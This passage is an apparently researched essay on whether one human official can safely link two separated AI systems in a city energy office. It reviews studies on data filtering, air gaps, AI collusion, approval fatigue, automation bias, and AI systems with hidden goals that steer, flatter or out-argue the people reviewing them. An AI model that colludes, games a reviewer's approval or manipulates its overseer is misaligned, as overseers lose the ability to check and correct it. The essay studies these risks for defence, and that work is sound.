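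These experiments also removed a different kind of knowledge from the kind that matters most here. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reported the same pattern. Filtering had worked for whole fields of science or engineering but much less well for niche topics, and one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss model had failed. The paper left open whether a model could infer a dangerous ability from data that had passed every filter.

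Knowledge of people is spread across many documents. Engineering manuals contain warnings about careless users, and accident reports describe tired operators and managers who ignored advice. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. A technical system might learn basic psychology in the same way. Filtering out texts about how developers test and monitor AI looks more feasible than filtering out knowledge of people, because such texts are few and easy to recognise. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to these texts but have not tested this.

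### Building a separated pair on purpose

The city could not get such a pair by buying two leading models, because developers train those models on almost everything. General-purpose AI is useful because of its broad knowledge, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and filtering such large datasets is expensive and prone to error. Most large developers do filter their data for safety, but usually for purposes other than creating such a pair. For example, Beam's developers removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and left filters aimed at individual harms for later (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

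Developers might not have to train two models from scratch. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes methods that concentrate knowledge of a chosen subject in particular parameters during training, so that developers can delete those parameters afterwards. In principle, one training run could then produce a strategic system without engineering knowledge and a technical system without political knowledge. The two would still share most of their weights, and these methods also depend on someone labelling enough of the data correctly.

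Some researchers want specialist models for reasons unrelated to safety. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose small models with superhuman ability in a single field, which they expect to use less energy and reason more deeply than one enormous general model. Such models could be close to what a human-linked pair needs. But in their design, software divides each request, sends the pieces to the specialists and combines the replies. If the industry moved this way, the city might be able to buy a good technical system, but it would have to replace that software with an official.

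### Networks isolated from the internet

Engineers have long used a similar arrangement to protect machinery. Some plants keep their control computers off the internet and the office network, a separation called an air gap, and staff carry files across on removable drives. A careful plant also has someone review each transfer. The reviewer can check where a file came from and why it needs to cross, scan it for known malicious code and keep a record.

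Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged industrial equipment, shows that an air gap can hinder an attack without keeping it out. The computers that engineers use to program industrial controllers often have no internet connection, so Stuxnet's makers could not count on sending it instructions once it arrived. They had to build everything it needed for the sabotage into the program beforehand. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the security company Symantec, estimates that this might have taken five to ten main developers six months, plus a copy of the target's equipment for testing. An air gap therefore denies an attacker live control and makes an attack much harder to prepare. Evidence on how often a human reviewer catches a bad file is harder to find.

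Stuxnet's makers relied on people to carry it between computers. The program copied itself onto removable drives, hid its files and started automatically through a flaw in the way Windows handled shortcuts. Every copy recorded which computers it had infected and when. From these records, Falliere and colleagues traced 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one of them, a single infected drive went into three computers on the same day, two of them 17 seconds apart according to the timestamps. Whoever held the drive may well not have known it was infected.

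An older version is even closer to the official's situation. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found that this version was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software for programming controllers. Engineers shared these files on drives or by email as part of their normal work. A reviewer could have correctly concluded that such a file was genuine and that the plant needed it.

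Checking the result did not help much either, because Stuxnet hid its changes to a controller and engineers looking for rogue code would not have found any. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, argues that plants that responded by emphasizing air gaps, antivirus software and security patches had misunderstood the attack. He also cautions that the damage at Natanz, the Iranian uranium plant Stuxnet targeted, remains unclear because nobody has published how many controllers it infected. Symantec suggests that Stuxnet may have entered through a contractor, but acknowledges that this is speculation. The case is good evidence that people can carry something between systems without seeing it, but much weaker evidence of how much harm followed.

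Unlike those engineers, who copied files, the official reads a memo and types a new specification on a clean computer, so a hidden program can't get across. AI outputs can also contain hidden content that a human reader doesn't notice, and rewriting them in one's own words removes much of it. But rewriting doesn't stop the leaks in the ten cycles, because the official included those facts on purpose. It is also impractical for a control program of many thousands of lines, the largest thing that leaves the technical system, so the official has to copy the program onto the grid's computers much as the engineers copied their project files.

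### Whether the systems would work together

The ten cycles leak information even if neither system is trying to pass it on. It would be worse if the two systems cooperated against the city and used the official as their messenger. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can readily prevent this kind of collusion, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* republishes the argument with an introduction.

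The argument is based on elementary game theory. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that communicate freely, make repeated decisions and see what the others do. It is harder among many actors with different histories and opposed objectives, especially if they can communicate only through narrow channels, make one decision at a time and know little about their circumstances. It is also fragile if one defector can ruin it. Drexler adds that good engineering favours the conditions that make collusion harder. Developers who want reliable answers will have several systems compete to propose them and several others look for faults, and any one of the critics might expose a deceptive answer.

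The energy office meets only some of these conditions. Its two systems have different roles, different knowledge and one narrow channel between them, and if each holds half of what a plan needs, either can block it by refusing. But there are only two of them, they work on the same grid every month, and each sees the results of the other's work through the official. A strict restart rule would make every task more like a single decision, but it would also make the systems less useful, as described earlier. If both systems are copies of one model, they are also similar and might reach the same plan without communicating.

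The office also has no AI critics. Drexler's argument depends heavily on systems that find fault with other systems, but here only the official and two human reviewers do this. The city could buy a second strategic system from another developer to criticize the first one's memos, and a second technical system to test the first one's programs. That would be closer to what Drexler had in mind, but the official would have four systems to keep apart and roughly twice as much to read.

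In cycle 6, the technical system honestly reported which false commands would still get through. A strategic system trying to use those commands would not need the technical system to collude with it, so better defences against collusion would not change what happened.

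## Can one person understand and check what they are joining?

To stop the leak in the ten cycles, the official would have had to notice that a few working false commands and the names of four substations together provide a way to attack the grid. The understanding condition requires the operator to notice such combinations reliably before approving the combined product. A fair test starts by assuming that the operator means well and that neither system is trying to mislead anyone.

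### Harm that exists only in the combination

Suppose the strategic system's memo recommends that the utility text households at nine o'clock to say the postponement is ending, because they tolerate it better when they know this. The text would also remind them that they can switch their device back on themselves. The technical system's program brings devices back gradually over an hour, and its simulations assume that people who override it do so at scattered times, as they did in the trial district. About 15,400 devices are off on a typical evening. If two thirds of their owners switched them back on within a minute of the text, 18 megawatts of demand would return, perhaps enough to black out part of the city.

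The plan fails because the message makes the simulation's assumption false. Even an excellent public communication specialist and an excellent engineer would miss this if one reviewed only the message and the other only the program. The official can catch it only by knowing about the assumption, foreseeing how people react to a text message and considering the two together, and may be a specialist in neither field.

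*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in governments that use AI to help decide whether to go to war. The people who fit such a system into a government stand between developers, who seldom know much about politics or the military, and politicians and officers, who seldom know much about the technology. They have to understand both groups, which may hardly understand each other. In one of the paper's historical examples, Japanese operators in the Second World War reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. The paper contains no measurements, but the example shows how a strong technical component can fail because of the way people use it.

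The closest study with measurements, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), is about AI agents that ask permission before they act. It describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who connects the request with the earlier step can see that sending the file would break the user's rule.

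The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and divided the volunteers into four groups that saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
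| Also the user's rule and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the exact details of the action, the rule and the history. Stating the combined effect seems to have helped further, but with only 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Stating the effect made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, as both better-informed groups approved 7 of 30 such requests.

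The official has one advantage over these volunteers, because he or she has worked on the project for months and wrote the specifications. But the volunteers in those two groups had a written rule to check each request against. The energy office has no rule against a text message at nine o'clock, and nobody could list in advance everything a combined plan must not do.

### Outputs that are easy or hard to verify

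Some of what the two systems produce needs little judgement to check. A program can verify a formal proof line by line, and the reader doesn't have to know how an AI found it. An engineer can put a design through independent simulations and then build a prototype. The official can confirm the 27 megawatts by reading the meters for a few weeks. These checks work for non-experts too, as long as somebody has asked the right question, because a proof establishes only the theorem as written and a simulation covers only the conditions someone included.

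The memo is harder to check. Its forecast that one household in ten will leave the scheme can be tested only after the city raises the limit. Its advice to hold the vote before the autumn election may never be testable, because the council votes once and nobody can observe the result of voting at another time. Müller and colleagues describe the same difficulty in decisions to start a war, which they contrast with encryption. People who encrypt a message know exactly what they want, and they can discover a failure when the enemy acts on what it has read. After a country decides to start a war, nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. There are also few earlier decisions to learn from, and each usually involves a different enemy.

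A design's long-term effects are also hard to verify, though for a more practical reason. The city would need ten years to measure what ten years of postponed charging does to car batteries. A plan that joins a well-tested program to an untestable forecast is no easier to verify than the forecast, and a successful simulation may make the whole plan look better supported than it is.

Programmers make a similar mistake when code passes its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions had warned that these tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the fault in just 28 of 71 cases.

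In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the supplied tests. In only 35 did targeted checking produce evidence that could reveal the fault, and in five of those the participant did not understand the evidence. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would never expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. Participants who missed a fault rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases, so asking the official "are you sure?" would probably do little to reveal a missed fault.

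### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on human approval. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software, and in its usual manual mode it asks the user for permission before it runs a command. The experiment compares users' decisions with those of auto mode, an automated check that reviews commands in the user's place.

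Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

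The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Having a tester check the commands that auto mode allowed would have added little protection. Auto mode missed 116 commands in total, and the testers refused only six of them, or about one in twenty. By contrast, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved.

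The falling detection rate fits *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when a system asks someone to approve many mostly harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. The detection rate may also have fallen because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

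There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to an operator. The testers were working on artificial projects and had nothing of their own to lose. They only made decisions about individual commands during a programming session, and never had to judge how two pieces of work fit together. Anthropic was also promoting a product in the same article, which announced that auto mode would become the default for many users.

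An earlier test of the automated check, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a somewhat less favourable result. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Some of these cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people had caught those unaided. Even in the August article, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment did not test how well people review changes they know are important.

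### Plans and single permissions

The same article gives more encouraging figures for human review from real use. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Approving a plan is much closer to the official's job than approving a command. People may therefore pay more attention when they judge how a whole piece of work fits together, in which case the 13.6% would be too pessimistic for a human link.

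That explanation is plausible, but several others would produce the same figures. Most single actions are harmless, as Anthropic points out, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Plans leave more room for disagreement, and a user may reject one because they prefer a different approach or want changes to a first draft. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that software practitioners care about whether an action matches what they wanted, as well as whether the agent has permission to take it.

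Plans are also easier to read, because they describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt often shows only a command. Approving a command to run a setup script, for example, authorises whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle users' files and found that uninformative prompts had contributed to 31 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without any prompt. Someone who rejects more plans than commands may pay equal attention to both but understand only the plans.

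The main limitation of the 39% figure is that it covers only rejections. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans users approved. Results were less encouraging in an experiment where the flaws in the plans were known. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plan before it was carried out.

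People tended to trust both the sound plans and the flawed ones. The score for how well their trust matched a plan's quality ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for sound plans, depending on the task and the group, but only from 0.03 to 0.27 for flawed ones. One flawed plan combined two transactions into a single step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan unchanged got the right result, and only about one in ten of those who could edit it did. Editing also made the sound plans slightly worse, lowering their average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Some of the Claude Code plans that users rejected may likewise have been good ones that the users failed to improve.

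*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single action. In the energy office, a plan that says "notify households when each postponement ends" sounds considerate, but the danger is in the timing and in one assumption behind a simulation. A summary for the council would probably leave out both, so even an attentive reader would miss them.

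### Automation bias and loss of skill

Approval fatigue builds up over many requests, so the official, who makes only a few decisions in each cycle, should suffer from it less than a programmer. But *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, can affect even a single decision. The official may read a whole memo slowly and still not look for anything that would contradict it.

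A well-presented account of how an AI reached its answer can make this worse. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result despite human review. In a later study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then designed a new display that helped people find errors faster, but it didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Each of these studies had only 12 participants, but the results agree with the high confidence that Dissanayake and colleagues found.

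A machine that performs well adds to the problem, because people monitor reliable systems less closely. Human-factors researchers have long known about this effect, which they call complacency. Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs of it within a single session. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, a technical system that is nearly always right gives the official very little reason to stay alert for errors.

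Over years, the official may also lose the ability to check. Lisanne Bainbridge's classic 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, as Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, argues that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the work that gave them the experience to step in when the automation fails. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated everything.

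An official who has spent years doing calculations like the one behind the 27-megawatt figure will notice when a result is ten times too large, but a successor who has only read the technical system's answers may not. Having an official link the two systems slows this loss of skill, because the official has to rewrite each output. But rewriting gives the official practice in translating between policy and engineering, and very little practice in doing either.

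### Whether people improve on the better system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments with different scoring systems, it used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

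On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one study illustrate the difference. In recognising birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. If so, the official may not know when to overrule either system, since each is supposed to be better than any person in its own field.

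The first analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Among its studies from 2022 and 2023, it found no overall gain or loss, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. But a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the loss again. It used AI agents to collect experiments on generative AI and to update the results as new ones appear. By October 2026 the collection held 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effects, because few experiments had tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

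One finding in favour of the human link is that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation and the studies differed in other ways too. The earlier analysis found only three experiments with such a fixed division of labour, too few for a clear result. A human-linked pair divides the work this way, with the official doing the integration and the systems doing the rest. Whether this helps should depend on whether the official integrates better than an AI would, and neither analysis tests integration separately.

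The safety argument is more about preventing disasters than about average performance, so an operator who makes most plans slightly worse could still be worth having if they stopped one disaster. But they would have to recognise it, and people who can't tell when to overrule an AI on hotel reviews are unlikely to be able to tell on a power grid.

### Fewer decisions and expert operators

Defenders of a human link can reply that most of these studies put ordinary people in poor conditions. The office could hire an official who knows the subject, ask for only a few large decisions, and allow days for each, which should help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing its user all the changes together, because people judge related actions better side by side. The official should see the text message and the restart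 schedule on the same page, for example.

Operators who make fewer decisions should still have more than one check at the end. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that checks at intermediate points reduced the time to complete a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. These results don't show whether people catch more dangers. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the method of oversight had a larger effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on their ability to correct them. Larger decisions also have more parts where a fault can go unnoticed.

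The evidence that expertise helps is stronger. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only seven participants were advanced, but the trend is clear. Experience with AI agents made no difference. An expert who catches 57% of faults is several times better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, if the two tasks are at all comparable. But if a project had five such faults, and the chance of catching each was independent of the others, the expert would catch all five only about 6% of the time.

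An operator also needs expertise in two fields. A grid engineer who became the energy office's operator might reach the experts' rate on the control program but remain a beginner on the policy memo. Few people know both fields well, and an operator would need to know them well enough to judge systems that outperform the specialists. The city could instead appoint one expert for each field, but somebody would still have to think about the two halves together.

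Another remedy is to have software assemble the evidence, as in the last row of the table above. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file came from and what the agent did with it. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its record of those steps. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, so they recommend linking every statement to evidence the reviewer can inspect.

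In a human-linked pair, such software would have to read the outputs of both systems, and if it could send anything back to either one, the official would no longer be the only link. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested avoids part of this danger because it uses fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. For the same reason, it could show the official which simulation a program had passed, but not that a text message would make thousands of people press a button at the same time.

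## Can the strategic system steer the operator?

The nine o'clock text message was an honest mistake, and the official only had to notice it. A strategic system that steers the official is a harder problem because it influences which mistakes the official looks for. The independence condition requires that neither system can influence the official in this way.

The arrangement makes the condition hard for the strategic system to meet. The system is good at predicting people, and an official who answers every memo is easier to learn about than a council or a voter. Unless the office restarts the system, after a year it has a record of which arguments the official accepted and which figures they questioned. The official is also its only route to the technical system. Employing more operators would not clearly help, since a system that needs only one messenger could rely on the most trusting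 of ten. But with a single operator, no colleague reads the memos closely enough to notice if that person's judgement has drifted.

The strategic system could steer the operator without being hostile. If developers reward memos that officials rate highly, they train the system to produce whatever officials like, which may include a confident tone and a conclusion they already preferred.

### Auditing a system that models its auditor

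Kumar and Garrabrant explain why a person's approval is weaker evidence about an AI that models people. In their example, engineers ask a very capable AI to design the public transport of a new city. They first test it on invented data, and it produces reasonable-looking designs with supporting arguments and measurements. Whether the engineers should trust it depends partly on whether it models people. If it knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI doesn't know how to make a bad one look good. If it also knows what people approve of, it can aim for approval directly, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one.

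A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share *s* of the plans reaching the official are sound, and that the official approves a sound plan with probability *a* and an unsound one with probability *b*. The chance that an approved plan is sound is then:

P(sound | approved) = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

In an invented example, half the plans are sound, and the official approves 90% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones. An approved plan then has an 82% chance of being sound. A system that learns what the official overlooks raises the approval rate for unsound plans, even if the official is just as careful as before. If that rate rises to 60%, an approved plan has a 60% chance of being sound. If it rises to 90%, the chance is 50%, the same as for any plan before review, so approval carries no information.

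Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's score shows how well they know the subject if they studied it, but if they studied only past papers, it mostly shows that they can pass exams.

Keeping knowledge of people out of the system reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When engineers reject flawed designs and adjust the system until the flaws disappear, they also select for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, whereas a system that models people can aim for approval during every task. The energy office creates similar pressure when it passes its reviewers' objections to a system, as it did with the technical system in cycle 10. A reviewer whose comments never reached either system would give a more independent opinion, but the systems would repeat mistakes that those comments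 could have corrected.

The argument applies least where the official doesn't have to judge, such as when reading an electricity meter, because a persuasive memo can't change the reading. It applies most to advice that nobody can test, such as holding the vote before the autumn election. Kumar and Garrabrant offer the argument as a reason for caution and did not measure the size of the effect.

### False statements, selection, framing and trust

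An adviser is useful only if it influences its reader, so the independence condition can't forbid all influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound arguments and leaves the person free to weigh them, from manipulation, which gets around the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

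In the energy office, the official could go wrong in at least four ways:

- False statements: the memo reports no complaints from the trial district, although the utility logged dozens.
- Selective truth: the memo gives accurate figures for the three districts where the scheme went well and leaves out the other nine.
- Framing of options: the memo offers a choice between a third evening and blackouts, without mentioning that the city could buy batteries.
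- Earned trust: after forty accurate forecasts, the official stops asking for the data behind the next one.

The official can catch the false statement by opening the complaints log. Selection and framing are harder to catch, because every sentence the official checks will be true. Trust is the hardest of the four to deal with, because an adviser that has been right forty times deserves more trust than a new one.

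*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that people wrongly picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. In its example, a politician ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the same AI later suggests that a longtime adviser is disloyal, the politician has good reason to listen. The politician asks for the evidence against the claim, and the AI gives the weakest counterarguments available. A colleague who distrusted every answer would avoid being misled this way, but would work more slowly and might lose out to people who trusted the AI.

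The post deliberately assumes a worst case, in which an AI tries to make people believe falsehoods and no precautions are in place. Its story also depends on the AI reaching the politician's staff, constituents and news, so that several seemingly separate sources agree. The city's strategic system reaches only the official, who can still ask colleagues who have never read its memos. This is an advantage of the arrangement, but a smaller one if those colleagues get their information from similar systems.

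### AI against trained persuaders

Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly whether AI persuades better than skilled people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

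| Persuader | Average shift beyond the comparison group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with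 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, and the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims closely predicted persuasion (*R*² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit).

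Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). An official's feeling that something in the memo is wrong would therefore be a poor way to detect false claims.

Other findings are more encouraging. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so knowledge may protect an operator a little. The effects also faded, from an initial shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But an official who sends the specification the same afternoon would act before the effect had faded.

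### Hidden goals and manipulative language

Nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that scanning memos for pressure tactics would be a poor way for the energy office to catch steering. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants read a set of one-sided information cards. The others chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one option. In half of these chats, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone.

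In the conversations about policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. Yet participants' opinions and actions did not differ detectably between the two versions. The instruction to manipulate did increase some effects on investments and supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, and attacks on other people or groups with more, but these correlations may not be causal.

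The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, and the results in India differed from those in the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one subject or country are weak evidence about another. By the same reasoning, the city cannot use any of these figures to predict how an official would judge energy policy.

A smaller trial also found that an assistant with a hidden goal can steer people without being given manipulation tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems. One assistant tried to help, a second had a hidden goal, and a third had a hidden goal plus established psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the first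 assistant, 42.3% with the second and 41.5% with the third. About 86% of participants in these scenarios called the second assistant helpful, almost the same share as for the first. The official's satisfaction with the memos is therefore weak evidence that they are harmless.

### A fund that is worse in every market

People can reasonably disagree about a policy, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) uses a choice with a correct answer. Participants first decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. Fund A charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

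Both funds multiply what remains by the same market return, so an investor who puts in *x* units only has to compare (*x* − 2) × 0.91 for A with (*x* − 6) × 0.97 for B. For 100 units these come to 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better whatever the market does. For 66 units or fewer, A is always better.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The share rose to 87.2% when a chatbot promoted that fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. Warning investors that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference, as 35.2% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Ordinary people who earned a commission for promoting the worse fund were less persuasive than the chatbot, and 48.8% of the investors they advised chose the better fund. With professional financial advisers, the share was 38.4%, which the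 experiment could not distinguish from the chatbot's result.

These figures also show roughly how well human approval separated right recommendations from wrong ones. A random draw decided which fund the chatbot promoted, so its recommendation was about equally likely to be right or wrong. Investors followed 87.2% of the right recommendations and 65.6% of the wrong ones. By the formula above, a recommendation that an investor followed had a 57% chance of being right, only slightly better than chance. The same calculation gives 61% for the ordinary human advisers. Kumar and Garrabrant would expect a difference in this direction, but the experiment doesn't test their argument because it didn't include a chatbot without knowledge of people.

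Being good at the task did not provide much protection. Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Doing the multiplication first would have protected them. The official's 27-megawatt calculation is a check of this kind, but much of the memo can't be checked by calculation.

### Consultants who challenged the model

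In all these experiments, researchers gave the AI a side to argue. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues instead observed what happened when professionals questioned a model's answers during a task. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study involved 244 consultants. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the analysis of persuasion covers 72 who tried to check the model's answers, with 4,339 prompts in all.

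When a consultant challenged the model, it often argued harder for its original conclusion. At first it added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same recommendation. After further questions, it combined claims about its credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't requested, which could overwhelm their expert judgement.

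Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may have had no correct answer. A student with a defensible analysis would also defend it. The criticism is fair, and an adviser that gave way whenever the official disagreed would be useless. Consultants who received more arguments were also not necessarily persuaded by them.

Even so, the study notes that the most natural way to check a memo, asking the strategic system whether it is right, gives the system another opportunity to argue for it. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, which the official could do by opening the complaints log or calling the patients' group.

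### From paid participants to a trained operator

Most participants in these studies were paid volunteers who talked to an AI for a few minutes about something that would hardly affect them. None was a trained operator linking two AI systems that would be dangerous in combination. The official, by contrast, knows that the memo comes from an AI, and can spend several days checking it against data and consulting colleagues. Moving someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is also far easier than getting an engineer to help build a weapon.

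Experience might also help. *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), which reports an earlier experiment, found that an AI persuaded people less and less as the session went on. People may have learned to recognise its style, or the novelty may have worn off.

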